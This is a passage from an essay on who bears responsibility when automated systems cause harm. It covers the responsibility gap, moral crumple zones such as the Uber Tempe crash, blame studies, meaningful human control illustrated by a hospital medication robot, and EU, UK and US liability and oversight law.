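- empirical: its facts and principles seemed sound, but the result was bad;
- evaluative: staff had no way to correct or override it.

Separating these grounds is useful because they call for different repairs. A better sensor won't help if the home has given privacy too much weight. The framework also covers how widely the harm spreads, from one person to the whole world, and the stage of development at which the objection arises. But the person objecting assigns the urgency scores without a fixed scale, so a home could not use them to compare two complaints. The framework also doesn't specify who must answer the daughter, or by when.

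Aijaz gives three imagined cases as illustrations, including a robot vacuum cleaner that injures a pet turtle, and reports no trial with real complainants. She acknowledges that outsiders usually object only after a machine is released, when it may already have made millions of decisions, and that a problem becomes easier to contest once it affects a community rather than one person.

The proposal closest to practical use is *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), which asks developers to keep a public log of what a system optimises, why they chose that goal, what evidence would prove them wrong, and what they have changed since release. The team wrote sample reports for existing systems, including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 and the film recommender MovieLens. The samples show that the format can describe real systems, but not whether affected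 people would read the reports or whether developers would act on their objections.

A report of this kind on the care-management algorithm would have had to state that the score predicted spending, and what would count as evidence that spending was a poor measure of illness. A patients' representative could have challenged the use of spending without knowing any statistics.

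## Assigning responsibility to people who can bear it

A patients' representative who challenges an algorithm needs somebody to answer her. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that for some machines there may be no such person. His argument has five steps:

1. We can justly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives.
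2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she answers for the results when it works as described. The manufacturer answers when it doesn't.
3. A machine that learns during use changes its own behaviour, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do in a particular case.
4. Supervision often can't make up for this, because the machine has information that people lack, acts too quickly, or works where no expert is available.
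5. Some harms will therefore have nobody whom we can justly hold responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a more advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then collides with a small child while galloping. Sony didn't program it to gallop, and the parents didn't ask it to. Matthias thinks society could avoid such cases only by giving up learning machines, which he considers unrealistic.

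Much medical software doesn't learn during use and changes only when its maker updates it, so the third step applies to fewer systems than he expected. But engineers can't predict everything a fixed neural network will do either, so the argument works almost as well for these networks as for machines that learn.

Johnson and Noorman reply that any such gap would come from people's own decisions to release the machine without practices that assign responsibility. Sony might not foresee the gallop, but it can decide whether to sell a robot dog that changes its gait around children, and how fast the dog can run. People are responsible for the risks they take, such as letting an untrained dog off the lead in a playground, as well as for results they control.

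Matthias partly concedes this. In a footnote about a lift that learns, he says its maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point". Johnson and Noorman treat it as the main point, and they seem to be right. Accidents will still happen after careful testing and a reasonable decision to go ahead, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for those. But the same is true of many accidents that don't involve learning machines, and as Matthias notes, society already spreads their cost through taxes and insurance.

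### Systems with many makers

The reply is less convincing when nobody decided to release the system as a whole. For example, a hospital might use a robot to hand out medicines on a ward at night. One company builds the body, another supplies the navigation, and a third licenses the language model that reads doctors' notes. Hospital staff connect the robot to the patient records. Each company tests its part properly. Then the language model's supplier releases an update that makes the model treat "hold if dizzy" as a comment instead of an instruction, and the robot gives a dizzy patient a drug he should not have had.

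As Johnson and Noorman would expect, people made every decision that led to this, but nobody decided to trust this particular combination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* also describes how working out afterwards who was responsible gets harder as a system becomes more complex. Johnson and Noorman could answer that the hospital's managers switched the robot on. But the managers may not have known about the update or had any way to test it. Blaming them for everything would be unfair because they lacked control, which is the reason Matthias gave.

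So the reply shows that people can prevent a gap, but not that they always have. To prevent this one, a single organisation would have to accept responsibility for the assembled robot before the robot started work. Its contracts would have to give it the suppliers' test results, notice of every update, and the right to refuse updates. Without those rights, it would be accepting blame for things it couldn't influence.

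### Moral crumple zones

People often end up responsible for automated systems without agreeing to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the system. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

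One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Misled by their instruments, the operators made the serious mistake of reducing the emergency cooling, which made the accident much worse. Elish also discusses Air France 447, whose pilots had to take over at an especially bad moment.

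In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Her death fits the pattern, though not perfectly. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, because the software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had set the Volvo's own emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's software was driving, and had cut the number of people in the car from two to one.

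The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vasquez was partly responsible, since her job was to watch the road. But Uber designed that job, and Bainbridge had explained 35 years earlier why people do this kind of job badly. Vasquez had the least say over how the car worked, yet she was the only person to face criminal punishment.

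### How people divide blame

Experiments give Elish's account some support. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the human more than the machine.

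Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022), in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, found a bias in the other direction. Participants judged crashes caused only by the automation more harshly than equivalent crashes caused only by the human, and they gave more blame to the automation and its creators.

The two results are compatible because the second study didn't involve shared mistakes. But shared mistakes matter more for supervisors, because when a person's job is to catch a machine's errors, any error that gets through and hurts someone will look like a failure by both. Giving a machine a human supervisor therefore creates the situation in which people blame the machine less.

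Mock jurors also consider what the machine advised. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 people to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. The cancer case showed a similar pattern.

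In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults about doctors whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants judged doctors more favorably if they had followed AI advice to give standard care than if they had rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, rejecting its advice did not protect doctors in the same way.

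All four studies used short written cases, while real juries hear experts and argue with one another. If real juries react the same way, though, a radiologist who worries about lawsuits has a reason to defer to the software even when she thinks it is wrong, which would make automation bias worse. One remedy is to tell the jury how often the software raises false alarms. Bernstein and colleagues found that this clearly reduced support for the patient in the brain-bleed case.

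### Meaningful human control

A better remedy is to avoid giving people responsibility for things they can't control. The idea of meaningful human control, which began in debates about autonomous weapons, is an attempt to define the control they would need. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it in 2018, and *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) builds on those conditions.

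The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. A medication robot that acts only on the prescription and the time of day doesn't track the patient's safety, because it will give a sedative to someone who is already too drowsy.

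Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or works with the system must properly understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and what is morally at stake. The ward would fail this condition if the nurse believed the robot checked for drowsiness while the engineers assumed she did.

The team, from Delft University of Technology, proposes four properties that designers can work towards:

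- The system has an explicit moral domain. Makers of self-driving cars already specify the roads and weather in which a car can drive itself. The team would add what the system ought and ought not to do. A hammer can injure someone, for instance, but that is not an acceptable use of it.
- People and machines have compatible pictures of the task, of each other's limits and of who is in charge. If a driver and a car each treat the other as being in control, nobody is steering.
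- People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A car that warns its driver at the last second leaves her with the authority to steer but not the ability to avoid a crash.
- There are explicit links between what the machine does and the decisions of people who know that they are morally responsible for it.

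### A nurse who supervises in name only

Suppose the medication robot asks a nurse to approve each dose on a touchscreen. She has 18 patients, and between ten and half past ten she receives 40 requests, one every 45 seconds. Hospital policy says that she is responsible for every dose. One patient's blood pressure has dropped since supper, but the new reading hasn't reached his record. The robot asks to give him his usual blood-pressure pill, the nurse approves it, and he faints on the way to the toilet and breaks his hip.

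| Property | What the hospital has | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Moral domain | Rules about corridors, lifts and barcodes | A rule that the robot gives only repeat doses to stable patients, and leaves refusals and changes to a nurse |
| Compatible pictures | A green tick, which the nurse reads as "safe to give" but which means "matches the prescription" | A list of what the robot has checked, with the time of each reading |
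| Ability and authority | A "reject" button, 45 seconds per dose, and a ten-minute form for each rejection | Fewer requests, a quick way to hold a dose, and time to visit the patient |
| Links to people | A log with the nurse's name on every approval | A log that also names who chose the checks, accepted the last update and set the staffing |

The nurse has the final say over every dose, yet the hospital fails on all four properties. The log makes this worse, because an investigator will find only one name in it.

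A fairer arrangement would divide responsibility according to what each person can do. The chief pharmacist, who has days to think and can consult the makers, could answer for which drugs the robot may give and what it must check first. A senior manager could answer for having enough nurses on duty. The nurse would answer for what she sees at the bedside and for holding a dose when something looks wrong. The tracing condition alone would not require this arrangement, because one well-informed engineer in another city could satisfy it.

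Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed the four properties through structured discussion among themselves and illustrated them with imaginary examples of driving and hiring. They don't report testing whether systems with these properties cause less harm or lead to fairer blame. They also accept that the boundaries of the moral domain will stay blurred, because people disagree about values. Their framework doesn't settle whose values count, and neither does Chopra and Singh's definition of an ethical system.

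### Whether robots could share the responsibility

Some philosophers would include machines in these practices. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Dane Leigh Gogoshin (2021) starts from P. F. Strawson's influential view that responsible agents are fitting targets of responses such as resentment, blame and gratitude. Gogoshin argues that the standard for being a fitting target is lower than philosophers usually suppose.

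In one of Gogoshin's examples, a man promises to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend's resentment stings, so the man may keep his next promise to avoid feeling that again. Nobody can see whether he now cares about promises for the right reason. In Gogoshin's view, our practices of holding people responsible don't require him to, because they shape behaviour much as training does. If reliable good behaviour is enough for people, then a robot that reliably follows moral rules also counts as morally responsible. Gogoshin leaves open whether anyone can build such a robot and whether admitting robots to the moral community would be desirable.

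According to Gogoshin, Christian List compares AI systems to companies, which can make moral judgements through ethics committees and compliance departments. Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility has several aspects, such as showing one's character through one's actions or being answerable for one's judgements, and that a machine might have one aspect without the others.

The most obvious objection to blaming a robot is that it can't feel the blame. Gogoshin replies that people need to feel blame in order to learn the rules, whereas a robot might follow them without feeling it. But if our practices work by shaping behaviour through approval and disapproval, as Gogoshin says, there seems little point in directing them at a robot whose behaviour they can't shape. If the medication robot makes a mistake, an engineer will have to fix it, because a nurse's scolding won't change what it does.

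People also need someone to hold responsible mainly when things go wrong. A robot that has just injured a patient has given them reason to doubt that it reliably behaves well, so it is least likely to meet Gogoshin's standard at those times.

Making a robot legally responsible could also shield its makers from liability. A company has money to pay damages and directors who can appear before an inquiry, but a robot has neither. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, and more than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, partly because of this danger. A robot can still help people answer for what happened by keeping an accurate record, reporting its own errors and showing what it checked.

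### What the law requires in late 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together these duties come close to the Delft team's rule about ability and authority.

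Neither duty applies yet. They were due to start for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them (Cooley). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The later date covers AI in medical devices (Mondaq), so it would probably apply to the medication robot.

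The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. It also weakens a more general duty on organisations, which previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough and now have to take measures to support that understanding. This change could matter for a nurse who misreads a green tick.

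American law treats human judgement as a reason to regulate less. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device. To qualify for this exemption, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance and relaxed its approach to some software that gives a single recommendation.

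Software can qualify for the exemption if clinicians are able to check its advice, even if they don't. In the trial with planted errors, wrong advice misled doctors who were free to reject it. A company could therefore meet the legal test with an explanation that few busy doctors would read.

In England, long-standing tests apply to negligence claims that name AI as a possible factor. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what she did (the Bolam test, 1957), provided this opinion stands up to logical analysis (Bolitho, 1997). NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the health service in England, says in guidance from September 2026 that no relevant case has yet clarified the standard of care for treatment that involves AI. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Bolam test still applies,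 and NHS trusts that use AI have a non-delegable duty of care, meaning they can't avoid it by handing the work to someone else.

NHS Resolution expects disputes about whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately and used it in line with training and regulatory approval, and whether anyone ignored its known limitations. It thinks claims are far more likely against the NHS organisation that treated the patient than against the software's developer. Its indemnity covers employees even when they use AI in unapproved ways, although it won't pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. So the nurse in the example would not have to pay the patient's damages herself, and the trust can bear that cost much more easily.

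Responsibility involves more than money, however. The same guidance says that clinicians should "always" check the results of an AI process before making a clinical decision. That is reasonable advice for a doctor reviewing one scan, but a nurse whose employer gives her only 45 seconds per dose cannot meet that standard, and a lawyer could quote it against her.

The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors, warns that clinicians could bear all the legal responsibility for a defective system because British law does not clearly define AI as a "product" (New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*). NHS Resolution says manufacturers may be liable when their systems fail, but product liability law may not cover harm that appears years later. It advises hospitals to include in their contracts a way to recover money from the manufacturer. A new EU directive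 explicitly treats software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026.

The National AI Commission, which advised the British government on regulating AI in healthcare, agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption. The government has accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Until ministers or the courts settle who is liable, a hospital's contracts will largely determine who pays.

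### Ben Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks rules like Article 14 can do harm even when everybody obeys them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibit fully automated decisions, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

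Green finds two faults in policies that require officials to oversee algorithms. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies require, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and seldom can tell the two apart. Second, the policies give false reassurance. An agency can defend a flawed or unfair algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, then blame the official if something goes wrong. A rule meant to protect the public can therefore help a bad system get adopted and also create a crumple zone.

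He proposes replacing human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for a decision must first justify using one at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on will work. The public, or its representatives, must review and approve the justification before the agency can go ahead.

The first stage is hard to dispute, and hospitals could adopt it without a law. Researchers have already shown how to test whether clinicians catch planted errors. But a stricter reading of Green's proposal could keep out useful systems. The case for the software in the Swedish breast-screening trial depended on the results for the women as a group, and didn't require proof that radiologists caught every mistake. A hospital should be able to defend a system in that way, as long as it says so openly and doesn't claim that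 its staff are a safeguard when they aren't.

Public approval is harder to arrange. A city council or legislature can vote on the government algorithms Green writes about, such as those that inform bail or child welfare decisions, but no elected body could examine every program that a hospital buys. A national regulator could review the riskiest ones in public, and patients' representatives could examine the rest.

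Before buying the medication robot, the hospital would have to test nurses on a realistic night shift, include some wrong doses among the 40 requests, and publish how many the nurses caught. If the nurses missed most of the wrong doses, managers could buy a safer robot or hire more nurses, but they could no longer tell patients that a nurse checks every dose.
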